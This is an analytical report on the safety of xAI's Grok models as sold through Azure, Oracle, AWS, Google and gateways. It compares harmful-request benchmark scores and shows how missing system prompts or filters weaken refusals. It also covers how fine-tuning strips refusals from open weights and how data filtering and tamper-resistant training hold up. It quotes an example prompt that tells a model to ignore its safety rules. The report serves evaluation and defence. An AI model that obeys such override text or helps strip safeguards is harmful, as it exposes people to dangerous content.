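Microsoft put the warning in its model catalogue, where customers choose a model to deploy. The company says Grok 4's weaker alignment results in a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. It also says the model may produce explicit content more readily than other models.

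The notice doesn't name the models in the comparison or give the size of the gap. Microsoft evaluates only the models it sells directly, not others in its catalogue such as Anthropic's models and open models from Hugging Face. The comparison behind "less aligned" therefore leaves out some of Grok's main competitors.

Microsoft's launch post contains benchmark scores for Grok 4's capabilities but no results from the safety tests. Microsoft referred readers to the catalogue for safety information and said that its filter, Azure AI Content Safety, was "on by default". The listed price of $5.50 per million input tokens and $27.50 per million output tokens included the filter and was nearly double what Microsoft had charged for Grok 3. A customer therefore presumably saves nothing by turning the filter off.

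Microsoft warned in the post that Grok 4 "is not a deploy and forget model". It advised customers to add checks suited to their own field, monitor the answers and keep adjusting, and said it would continue to "harden the model" and publish new safety scores. It didn't explain what hardening involved. A host can strengthen the filters or the prompt on its own, but further training of Grok 4's weights would normally require xAI's involvement.

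In the notice, Microsoft asks customers to write a safety system message as well as use the filter. Because the filter does not cover some harms, Microsoft also asks them to run their own evaluations before putting Grok 4 into production.

The safety message is the most important difference between the two texts. A company that builds a staff assistant after reading only the launch post might leave the filter on, check that the answers about holiday and sick pay are accurate, and watch the logs for a few weeks. It would have roughly followed the post, but its copy of Grok 4 may be running with no instruction to refuse anything. It would learn that it needs one only from the catalogue page.

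### What Microsoft's benchmarks measure

The notice doesn't include scores either. Microsoft puts them in a benchmark tab beside the notice and in a chart that plots each model's quality against its safety. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) introduced the chart in June 2025, a few weeks before Microsoft began testing Grok 4. The scores come from three public benchmarks, and Microsoft describes how it runs them.

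| Benchmark | What the score measures | Safer result | Azure's filters during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Share of harmful requests that the model carries out | Lower | Off |
| ToxiGen | How well the model recognizes hateful statements about 13 minority groups | Higher | Off |
| WMDP | Knowledge useful for biological, chemical and computer attacks | Lower | On |

HarmBench is the only one of these tests that measures how a model responds to harmful requests, and Microsoft bases its safety ranking on it. The requests cover seven subjects, including hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harassment, misinformation and copyright violations. Microsoft reports the attack success rate, which is similar to what xAI calls the response rate.

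The other two benchmarks, ToxiGen and WMDP, are easy to misread. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognize hate speech. Enkrypt AI's *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025) points out that a model that does this well might still write hate speech on request. Enkrypt AI runs a competing leaderboard, but the objection is sound. WMDP tests knowledge, so a model can look more dangerous because it is better at biology or chemistry. Microsoft leaves its filters on for WMDP but acknowledges that they don't target biological, chemical or cyber risks, which confirms the gap described in the previous section.

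Microsoft's use of the word "jailbreak" is confusing. In its notices on later Grok models, it writes that the chart illustrates their much higher jailbreak success rates, but its documentation for the benchmark specifies direct requests with no attack strategies. Enkrypt AI described the same method in July 2025. If Microsoft followed its documentation, the chart shows how often Grok answers plain harmful requests, a more basic failure than giving in to an attack. Microsoft may also have run separate jailbreak tests in its own review.

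A HarmBench score measures the model with its filters off, not the product that customers buy. It shows how the model responds when the filters miss a request or don't cover its subject.

Stanford University's results on the same benchmark give an idea of how large the gap may be. Its HELM project runs many models through identical tests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, HELM sends each request directly, as Microsoft does, and a classifier judges whether the reply is safe. The original benchmark wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists the HELM scores as of 3 November 2025 in *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). Its *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) covers AIR-Bench, which groups its requests into four broad kinds of risk. In both tables, 1 is the safest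 possible score.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Grok 4 came last on all three tests. On HarmBench, Stanford's classifier labeled about 60% of its replies unsafe, compared with 2% for GPT-5. Stanford AIMS Lab marks this benchmark as saturated, meaning the best models now score too close to the maximum to tell apart, which makes Grok 4's score of 0.40 stand out more. On the remaining tests in the first table, Grok 4 was within a few points of the others.

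These Stanford scores fit Microsoft's finding well, though Microsoft's own scores will differ because Stanford and Microsoft use different judges and may have accessed the model in different ways. The Stanford scores also suggest that Grok 4 was less of an outlier than "less aligned" might imply, since DeepSeek R1 did only slightly better on the two hardest tests.

### Why xAI's figures look so different

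In August 2025 xAI reported that Grok 4's answer rate was 0.00 for plain harmful requests and at most 0.01 for those with a jailbreak. A month later Microsoft was warning customers about the same model. The two companies don't strictly contradict each other, because xAI measured Grok 4 alone and Microsoft compared it with other models. A model could refuse everything in xAI's test and still do worse than its competitors on a harder one. But the gap between Stanford's 60% and xAI's near-zero rates is large enough to need an explanation.

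The choice of test alone can change the result a lot. Stanford's classifier judged 8% of Grok 4's replies unsafe on SimpleSafetyTests and 60% on HarmBench. xAI wrote its requests to show clear criminal intent, which probably makes them easier to refuse. It also tested Grok 4 with its safeguards on, while Microsoft runs HarmBench with its filters off.

This explains some of the gap between xAI's figures and everyone else's. It can't explain why Grok 4 is at the bottom of the table, because Stanford gave all six models the same requests.

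xAI's refusal policy covers crimes that risk severe harm to others. HarmBench also counts copyright violations and misinformation, much of which falls outside that policy. A model that reproduces a copyrighted text on request therefore fails HarmBench without breaking xAI's refusal rules. The same may be true of a model that gives dangerous instructions to someone who hasn't stated a reason, since that person hasn't shown the intent that xAI's policy treats as grounds for refusal.

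The finding on explicit content almost certainly belongs here. xAI lets API customers decide whether to forbid adult content, so its refusal test was unlikely to detect this. Microsoft treats sexual content as a harm and has a filter category for it.

Differences in standards probably don't explain all of the results, though. Grok 4 scored between 0.30 and 0.51 in each of AIR-Bench's four risk areas, so its weakness was not confined to one subject on which xAI is more permissive. Standards also don't explain the jailbreak results, unless the jailbreaks elicited content that xAI allows anyway.

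xAI credits much of Grok 4's good behaviour to the refusal policy in its system prompt prefix. Microsoft's documentation for HarmBench mentions no system prompt, and no source shows that Azure's copy of Grok 4 included xAI's prefix, so Microsoft may well have tested the model without it.

The security company SplxAI gave Grok 4 a safety score of 0.42% without a system prompt and 98.81% with a basic one. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 18.04% without a system prompt. If those figures are even roughly right, the prompt could explain both why xAI's results were so good and why Grok 4 did worse than models whose refusals depend more on their weights. But SplxAI's commercial interest is a reason for caution here too, and CyberScoop's report on the same test is not an independent check.

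Stanford's results may count against this explanation. Like SplxAI, Stanford must have used Grok 4 through a hosted service. If that service was xAI's own API and the prefix was already in place, Grok 4 gave unsafe replies to 60% of HarmBench prompts despite the prefix. But the Future of Life Institute's tables list the model version and not how or when Stanford accessed it, and xAI may have strengthened the prefix after Stanford finished.

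Different standards explain the explicit content, and different tests explain some of the gap between xAI's figure of zero and the other figures. The evidence does not show how much of the rest comes from the missing prefix and how much from weak training.

An Azure customer could partly answer that question without help from either company. HarmBench is public, so the customer could run its requests through Grok 4 twice, once with no system prompt and once with a written refusal policy, and count separately the requests that Azure's filters blocked. If the policy greatly reduced harmful responses, a host could fix most of the weakness with a short system prompt. If it made little difference, the customer would have to rely on the filters or choose another model.

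### The notices on later Grok models

Microsoft repeated the finding for later versions and made its demands on customers stricter.

| Model on Azure | Microsoft's safety finding | What it asks of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, September 2025 | "Less aligned" than other models | They should use a safety message and the filter |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | None in the launch post | No specific safeguards in the launch post |
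| Grok 4.1 Fast, February 2026 | "Less safe", with a higher risk of jailbreaks | They must use both |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | None in the launch post; one catalogue page repeats the finding on Grok 4.1 | They must use both, according to another catalogue page |
| Grok 4.3, 2026 | "Less safe", with a higher risk of jailbreaks | They must use both |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | None in the launch post or on the catalogue page | They can run their own evaluations |

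Microsoft's launch posts are consistently milder about safety than its catalogue. *Announcing the Grok 4 Fast Models from xAI* (Moneypenny, 2025) promoted the models' security and governance features but mentioned no safety results. For Grok 4.1 Fast, Moneypenny warned that the model "may demonstrate increased risks" and wrote that customers should use both safeguards. In the catalogue, Microsoft states that its tests found the non-reasoning version less safe, and it requires both safeguards.

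The Grok 4.1 notice is also more specific about the harms: hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence and the glorification of self-harm. Azure's filters cover the same four categories. This might reassure customers, since the filters target the faults that Microsoft found. It may equally mean that Microsoft looked hardest for the harms it already had categories for and tested less thoroughly for hacking and weapons.

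Microsoft gave its copy of Grok 4.1 a safety prompt that customers can't disable, but still published an unfavourable finding about the model. Microsoft doesn't say whether its testers ran the model with that prompt in place. If they did, the prompt is not enough to make Grok as safe as other models.

The documentation for Grok 4.20 is muddled. Moneypenny (2026), in *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry*, left out the safety finding and told customers they could apply their own content-filtering policies. Microsoft's catalogue page, *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026), does include a safety finding, but both the finding and the description of the built-in safety prompt are about Grok 4.1. The page also includes a warning that the model may handle complex reasoning less well than "the reasoning variant", although the page is for the reasoning variant. Microsoft seems to have assembled the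 page partly from older text, so buyers can't safely assume that every sentence describes Grok 4.20.

For Grok 4.3, Microsoft went back to a clear notice, nearly identical to the one for Grok 4.1 Fast. In it, Microsoft lists the same harms, requires the same two safeguards and tells customers to run evaluations suited to their own use before going into production.

As of 29 August 2026, Microsoft's page for Grok 4.6 did not include the warning. It listed the model's abilities and the uses Microsoft advised against, but no safety findings or required safeguards. Argon Systems' *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*, a repost of Microsoft's launch announcement, also gives no safety findings, but suggests that developers test the model on their own workloads before deploying it.

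Microsoft says it evaluates the models it sells directly, and Grok 4.6 is one of them, so it should have a result. Preview status doesn't explain the omission, because Grok 4.3 was also in preview and had a full notice. Grok 4.6 may have done well enough to need no warning, which would fit xAI's own figures and LatchBio's tests. But weeks earlier, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* had found that attackers could break the previous version, Grok 4.5, far more cheaply than the best competing models. A customer who moves from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.6 should probably keep the safety message until Microsoft publishes a finding.

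## Grok on other clouds and through gateways

Oracle, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google also sell access to Grok, and several gateways pass requests on to it. These services look much alike to a programmer because the customer's software sends text to a web address and gets an answer back, but the safeguards depend on who runs the model.

A host that runs Grok's weights replaces xAI's servers, so it would need its own copies of the safety prefix and input filters. A gateway that forwards requests to xAI leaves both in place. Who owns the machines doesn't determine which kind a service is, because a cloud company can let xAI operate the model on the company's hardware, as Oracle does.

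### Oracle: xAI operates the model

Oracle began selling Grok in June 2025, a month after Microsoft, and announced at the same time that xAI would use Oracle's cloud to train and run its next models (Oracle, 2025).

Oracle's documents differ on where Grok runs. An older page, *xAI Grok 3*, warned customers that xAI hosted the models externally and that a request might go to an xAI location. The *Generative AI Service FAQ* places Grok "on the xAI platform". The most specific document, *Generative AI Dedicated Cluster Shapes by Region*, says that xAI manages the models and that they run in an Oracle data centre, "in a tenancy provisioned for xAI" (a tenancy is one customer's separate area of a cloud). These descriptions are consistent if xAI moved its service onto Oracle's machines, or if "the xAI platform" means software that xAI runs there. For Google's Gemini, by contrast, the same Oracle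 service sends requests to Google's own locations.

Since xAI operates Grok on Oracle's cloud, it could easily put the same prefix and filters in front of the model as in its own API. For safeguards, Oracle would then be more like a gateway than a host. Oracle doesn't confirm this in its pages on Grok, and xAI may have set up the copy for Oracle's customers differently.

Oracle's contract is clearer about the rules, requiring anyone using Grok through its cloud to comply with xAI's acceptable use policy. The contract prints a version of the policy dated January 2025, but the current version on xAI's website may differ, and xAI can change it at its discretion. Oracle supplies the models and their output "as-is", without warranty, and disclaims all liability for them. It uses the same wording for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, so the clause isn't a judgment on Grok.

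It is less clear how xAI would enforce the policy. Users who break it risk action against their accounts, but Oracle customers have their accounts with Oracle. According to the FAQ, the servers that process Grok requests also retain no data. xAI could still block harmful requests as they arrive, but it would have no stored conversations to search for patterns of misuse.

### Oracle's filters return scores and leave the decision to the customer

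Oracle says in *Guradrails for OCI Generative AI* [sic] that it applies no guardrails by default to its ready-made models, though these include "basic built-in content filtering for outputs". Oracle doesn't describe this filter or name the models that have it, so it's unclear whether the filter covers Grok.

Customers can also call a separate service, ApplyGuardrails, which checks a prompt for harmful language, words on Oracle's blocklist, attempts to override the model's instructions, and personal information. It gives each of the first three a score of 0 or 1 and lists any personal details it finds.

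Oracle's example for ApplyGuardrails is a message that insults a manager named Jane Smith, tells the model to ignore all safety rules and asks for her home address and phone number. ApplyGuardrails scores the message 1 for harmful language and 1 for trying to override instructions, and marks "Jane Smith" as a person's name. It does not stop the message, so the customer's software must read the scores and decide whether to call Grok. If the developer leaves out that step, the check has no effect.

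Oracle's *Add AI Guardrails to OCI Generative AI Dedicated AI Cluster Endpoints* (2026) introduced a setting that rejects a request when it detects a violation, but only for models on dedicated clusters, which are machines reserved for one customer. Grok models aren't available on these clusters; according to Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*, customers can use them only on demand, paying for each call. A company can therefore have Oracle block harmful requests to Llama 4, which Oracle offers on dedicated clusters, but must build its own blocking for Grok.

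ApplyGuardrails wouldn't replace xAI's weapons filters either. Its categories are much like Azure's, covering hate, harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other material that a policy restricts. It combines them into one verdict, so customers can't set different levels of strictness for violence and sexual content, as they can on Azure. A calmly worded question about growing a pathogen would probably pass both companies' filters. Oracle has tested its moderation on a public dataset covering more than 38 languages, compared with eight for Azure's harm classifiers, but doesn't give the results in its guide.

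Oracle can also withdraw a model. It deprecated Grok 4 on 15 May 2026 and set 15 August as the date customers would lose access. A company that had spent months measuring how well Grok 4 refused harmful requests had three months to choose another model and repeat the work. Someone who has downloaded Grok 2.5 can keep using it without such a deadline.

### AWS: the model runs on Amazon's own system

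AWS offers Grok through Amazon Bedrock, its service for using models from many companies. Grok 4.3 was the first version there, Grok 4.6 followed on 18 August 2026, and AWS's *xAI* now also lists Grok 4.7.

AWS apparently runs the weights itself. *Introducing Grok on Amazon Bedrock*, a launch post that Jiang co-wrote for xAI, describes Grok 4.3 as running on Mantle, Bedrock's own engine for running models. The sample code in xAI's announcement is weaker evidence because it sends a request to an AWS address with an AWS key, and a gateway's sample code would do the same.

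The Grok 4.6 model card doesn't settle whether Bedrock's copy has xAI's prefix or filters.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) lists the account controls that work with the model: request logs, usage metrics and cost reports. These record activity but don't block it. If an employee used the company's account to write phishing emails, the logs could help the company find out afterwards, provided it had set up logging.

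AWS also offers Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filtering service that customers configure themselves. Customers should check whether it works with Grok before relying on it. AWS's page for Grok 4.6 lists the supported Bedrock features separately for each of the two endpoints (web addresses that accept requests), so the choice of endpoint may affect which safeguards are available. The choice also affects where AWS processes requests. One endpoint can keep them in a single region, such as Oregon, while the other routes them between regions. A German company using AWS's Frankfurt region can reach Grok 4.6 only through global routing, which may send its requests anywhere in the world.

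On Bedrock, Grok 4.6 uses "low" reasoning effort unless the customer changes it. SpaceXAI reports its refusal and jailbreak results at "high" effort, so those results don't cover Bedrock's default setting. The difference may be small, although the honesty instruction for Grok 4 Fast worked much better with reasoning than without.

Customers can turn reasoning effort down further for Grok 4.3. AWS describes the model's reasoning as always active but lists "none" among the effort settings, and xAI recommends "none" for speed on simple requests. Customers can't inspect Grok 4.6's reasoning for signs of trouble because Bedrock returns it only in encrypted form.

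Microsoft's unfavourable finding on Grok 4.3 probably also matters to AWS customers, because it mostly reflects the model and not Azure. An AWS customer who writes no system prompt and sets up no guardrail may be running the same weights without either safeguard that Microsoft requires.

SpaceXAI states that its acceptable use policy applies to Grok 4.6 whichever company sells it. AWS's page for the model links to a licence agreement and terms of use, which a customer would need to read to see whether they repeat xAI's policy or add AWS's own rules.

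### Google Cloud: a managed service with few details

Google Cloud offers Grok 4.20, 4.3, 4.6 and 4.7 as "managed APIs" on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, called Vertex AI on older pages. In its general guide, Google Cloud calls such products partner models and explains that customers don't need to set up or manage any machines. It describes Anthropic's Claude and Mistral's models in the same terms.

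"Managed" therefore means only that the customer doesn't run the model. Google could be running the weights on its own machines, xAI could be running them in a separate area, as at Oracle, or Google could be forwarding requests to xAI. xAI's *Community Integrations* tells developers to sign in with Google credentials and use the address Google provides, which is consistent with any of the three.

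A Google customer therefore can't tell from Google's page on Grok whether xAI's prefix and filters are in place. The page names no content filter, default or optional. It mentions acceptable use only in connection with quotas, where it says Google may give accounts different limits and may restrict access in some cases. Google can evidently act against an account, but the page doesn't specify whose rules it would enforce.

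Grok 4.6 is not open-weight, so a customer dissatisfied with Google's safeguards can't download the model and add their own. A newcomer could easily think otherwise, because Google refers customers to a guide on calling "open model APIs" for instructions on calling Grok.

### Gateways: the safeguards depend on where the request ends up

The gateways SpaceXAI names for Grok 4.6 are different kinds of businesses. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one API. Vercel hosts websites and apps, and Cloudflare runs a network that speeds up and protects websites. Snowflake and Databricks store and analyse business data, and offer AI models for working with it.

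In the simplest case, the gateway checks the customer's account, records the use for billing and forwards the text to xAI. The customer automatically gets xAI's safeguards, plus any checks the gateway adds.

When a gateway uses its own xAI account, xAI mainly lacks a direct link to the user, because requests from thousands of customers arrive under one name. xAI could ask the gateway to find the person responsible for a dangerous request, or it could cut off the gateway and all its customers. If the customer supplies their own xAI key, xAI can act against that customer directly.

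SpaceXAI's label doesn't prove that every company on the list forwards requests to xAI. Microsoft, AWS and Google also offer Grok 4.6, so a gateway could use one of them instead, or switch between providers according to price or speed. xAI's filter might then block a question about making a nerve agent, while a host without that filter passes an identical question to the model. The risk may be greater with data companies such as Snowflake and Databricks, because customers who keep sensitive records there may want the model to run in the same cloud as their data.

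Before relying on xAI's filters through a gateway, a customer should find out where the gateway sends requests and whether they can keep that route from changing. A gateway that always forwards to xAI is probably the safest indirect route for someone who has no filters of their own, though their data passes through two companies instead of one.

### The providers compared

| | Oracle | AWS | Google Cloud | Gateways listed by SpaceXAI |
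|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs Grok | xAI | Apparently AWS | Unsettled | xAI, if the gateway forwards to it |
| Whose machines | Oracle's, in an area set aside for xAI | Apparently AWS's | Unsettled | Unsettled for each gateway |
| Acceptable use policy | xAI's, through Oracle's contract | SpaceXAI's, according to its model card; AWS's terms unsettled | SpaceXAI's for Grok 4.6, according to its model card; Google's terms unsettled | SpaceXAI's, according to its model card; gateways' terms unsettled |
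| xAI's prefix and input filters | Unsettled, but xAI could apply them | Unsettled | Unsettled | In place where requests go to xAI's API |
| Host's filter on by default | A basic filter on answers; unsettled whether it covers Grok | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Host's optional filter | ApplyGuardrails, which returns scores but doesn't block; Grok not named | Bedrock Guardrails; unsettled whether it works with Grok | Unsettled | Unsettled |

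*"Unsettled" marks a question that the documents discussed above leave open. A provider's general terms or a customer's contract may answer it.*

### Grok for US government customers

AWS offers Grok 4.6 in both regions of GovCloud, a separate part of its cloud for US government agencies and their contractors. GovCloud East can process requests without sending them to another region, while GovCloud West routes them between regions.

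Oracle has also announced plans to offer Grok and Nvidia's Nemotron models to government agencies, for purposes such as situational awareness and cybersecurity (Guerra, 2026, *Oracle Expands AI Infrastructure Options for U.S. Government Customers*). Oracle's list of regions shows Grok only in three commercial US regions, in Virginia, Illinois and Arizona. The list leaves out US government regions, so it doesn't show whether Oracle has carried out the plan.

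These offers are evidence that agencies can buy Grok, not that an agency has tested it or found it safe. A government region's stricter rules about where data goes and who can reach it protect the agency's information, but they don't affect whether Grok will help an employee write malicious software. Isolation may also make xAI's own safeguards harder to keep. If requests can't leave the region, they can't pass through xAI's servers, and someone would have to install the prefix and filters inside it.

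An agency might also want fewer refusals for cybersecurity work. An analyst studying an attack on a government network may need Grok to explain how the malicious code works, and a cautious model could refuse. xAI's framework allows the company to relax its protections for vetted customers, so an agency's version could be more permissive than the public one. Neither AWS's page for Grok 4.6 nor Oracle's announcement states whether it is.

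SpaceXAI says the outside evaluators who used the unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 confirmed its findings on the model's hacking ability. Its account doesn't name them, so a reader can't tell whether a government body took part.

### What a customer can find out before signing up

Before opening an account, a customer can usually learn which versions of Grok a cloud offers, where it offers them and, on AWS, what they cost. At Oracle, customers can also learn who operates the model, which use policy applies and how the optional checks work. They can learn much less about the safeguards xAI normally supplies.

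xAI's published test results don't fill that gap. In the Grok 4.6 model card, SpaceXAI states that its results for refusing harmful requests also apply to Grok Build, its programming tool. It makes no such statement about any cloud company or gateway. Its list of places where people can use the model includes its own API and the gateways but not Microsoft, AWS, Google or Oracle.

The best approach is to ask the provider in writing whether anything comes before your system prompt and whether you may see it, whether xAI's filters for biological and chemical weapons screen your requests, and whether it will tell you if either changes. A provider that runs the weights should be able to answer all of these questions with more than a general assurance that the service is "enterprise-grade".

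Because services charge for Grok by the token, a customer with a trial account can look for hidden text directly by sending a single word and checking how many input tokens the service counts. A count in the hundreds would suggest that a long prompt came before the word. A low count is weaker evidence that there is none, because the provider may leave its own text out of the total. Oracle also reports cached tokens, which are text the service has recently processed and can reuse. If a customer's first short message already shows cached tokens, the service has probably put a standard prompt in front of it.

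A customer could then send the same set of plainly harmful requests to xAI's API and to the cloud provider, using the same version of Grok, the same reasoning effort and no system prompt. If the cloud copy answered far more of them, it would probably be missing something that xAI's API has. The test wouldn't show whether the missing part was the prefix or a filter.

Testing with jailbreaks is riskier for the customer. The version of xAI's policy in Oracle's contract forbids users to get around safeguards unless they belong to an official red team or have xAI's "official blessing". A company that tries published jailbreaks to check whether its chatbot is safe could therefore break the rules it agreed to. It should ask for permission first, and an Oracle customer may need to ask both Oracle and xAI.

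## Safeguards that can be built into downloadable weights

A company that uses Grok through a cloud service can ask the provider which filters are running. Someone who downloads Grok 2.5 runs the model themselves and can leave out any safeguard that isn't built into the weights. Developers can build safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests, keeping dangerous material out of its training data, or using training methods that aim to make the finished model hard to alter.

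Researchers test such protection by changing the weights as an attacker might, usually with further training, and then testing the model again. They often measure the attack in steps, each one a small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples. A safeguard that lasts for more steps takes more computation to remove.

### Refusals learned in post-training

Refusal training changes how a model responds but mostly leaves its knowledge in place. A model trained to decline questions about nerve agents still has the chemistry it learned earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

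Anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that people have trained further specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removal burdensome.

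Refusals can also weaken by accident when a model is trained on ordinary, harmless data, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A shop that trained Grok 2.5 on its customer-service transcripts might end up with a less cautious model, and it wouldn't notice unless it tested the refusals again.

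The most thorough developer test of a model without its refusals came from OpenAI, before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers produced a version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch.

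In one biology test, the released model scored 0 because it declined to answer, but after the further training it scored above the human experts. A buyer who saw only the first score might conclude that the model knew nothing useful about the subject. The training helped less with finding errors in laboratory protocols, where the model still fell short of the experts.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had placed below the "High" risk level in its safety policy. The altered model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests, but worse on the rest and at hacking. In outside tests by SecureBio, which also advised xAI on its weapons filters, it performed about as well as o3. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory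 Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field.

OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and had an interest in its model passing. But Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same further training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

The case for releasing gpt-oss was that the model, even with its refusals removed, was too weak to add much to what attackers could already get. xAI's release page for Grok 2.5 does not include this comparison.

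### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learns a subject, an attacker has little to recover and must teach the model that subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, provides the best evidence that this safeguard works. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some learned from all the text, and others from a version without material related to biological weapons.

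The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. A classifier then judged the remaining documents by their content, so a harmless article on the history of cholera could stay in. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the blocklist caught, about 8% of the main training text.

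O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with the biology questions from WMDP, the knowledge test that Microsoft also runs on Grok. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of general knowledge or common sense.

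The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps to teach them the missing material, but the models' scores stayed low. Models protected by the best existing post-training methods lost that protection after less than a tenth as much training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles also quickly weakened their protection, but made no difference to the filtered models.

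The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would have cost around $100 at the prices Grok-1 users paid to rent two somewhat older ones. A determined attacker could afford much more computing, so the result doesn't show that filtering would stop one. Casper and colleagues suggest that collecting suitable training text might be a bigger obstacle than the computing, but nobody has established how big an obstacle it is.

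The models were also small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the public WMDP questions. The test measures factual knowledge, but a real attack would also require practical skill.

The most important limitation is that filtered models can still use missing information when the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract that contained each answer. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore explain dangerous material that it had never learned. The researchers note that a person with the same search engine could read the material directly, so the model might add little. That seems right for simple facts but less so for a difficult paper that a beginner couldn't understand alone. Casper and colleagues add that human experts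 search better than beginners, and that no one has tested whether the same is true of large models.

#### Why filtering did less for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with much less effect. It cut several biology datasets by about half, then compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without that cut. Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but the two performed about equally.

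Most likely, half of the material was still enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter caught. Size may also matter, because gpt-oss-120b is far larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. If they do, the *Deep Ignorance* results may not predict how well filtering would work on Grok 2.5, which is about 40 times as large as the models tested there.

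Results also depend on the type of harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), for example, an image generator trained without any images that the researchers classed as unsafe still produced unsafe ones 16.6% of the time. After further training on only safe images, the rate rose to 25.3%, a bigger increase than in models that had seen unsafe images from the start.

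A model can produce an insult or an offensive picture by combining ordinary things it learned elsewhere, but it can't work out the details of a virology experiment so easily. Filtering the training data might therefore have kept much of the weapons knowledge out of a Grok model, but would probably have done little to prevent antisemitic posts or fraudulent emails. It is less clear whether filtering suits hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, and Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question.

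#### Filtering has to begin before training

Two 2026 papers have tried to make the method more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* examines filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. It acknowledges that information with both good and bad uses is hard to filter correctly, but still considers filtering the safer option while post-training safeguards are so weak. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* studies adding safety-focused text to the training data at different points. The safest models were generally those that received it at or near the beginning of training.

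Filtering data before training is awkward for xAI because it releases weights only when a model is out of date. It would have to filter the data a year or more before any release, for a model that is going to be its best product and that some customers will want to use for help with biology. It could train a second, filtered version for release, but that would be expensive for a model it expects to give away. Grok 3 finished its main training before February 2025, so if xAI didn't filter the data then, it can't do so now without training the model again.

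### Training that aims to resist tampering

A developer who has already trained a model can try to make its safeguards harder to remove. In one method, the developer repeatedly alters the model as an attacker would and adjusts the weights until the alterations no longer remove the safeguards. Another, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects and is meant to leave the rest unchanged.

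Researchers who invent such methods often report that they withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of harmful training examples. The methods do much worse when other people attack them. Casper and colleagues found that the best methods then last only several hundred training steps, and that those which last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method out of their comparison partly for this reason.

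The people who design a safeguard choose which attacks to test it against, and they may not look hard for one that works. *TamperBench* (2026) describes the field as having a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because studies assume different attackers and measure success differently. It runs a common set of attacks, each with many settings, so that a defence can't pass merely because the tester configured an attack badly. Until developers report results on a shared test like this, readers can conclude little from the claim alone that a model is "tamper-resistant".

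In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models that also had circuit breaking mostly resisted answering even when given an abstract that contained the answer, while filtering alone did not produce this resistance. But no defence held when the researchers combined further training with supplied text.

They had less success teaching the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the sensitive papers inaccurately and added the results to the training text, hoping that an attacker would have to correct the models' errors as well as fill gaps in their knowledge. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even inaccurate biology made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

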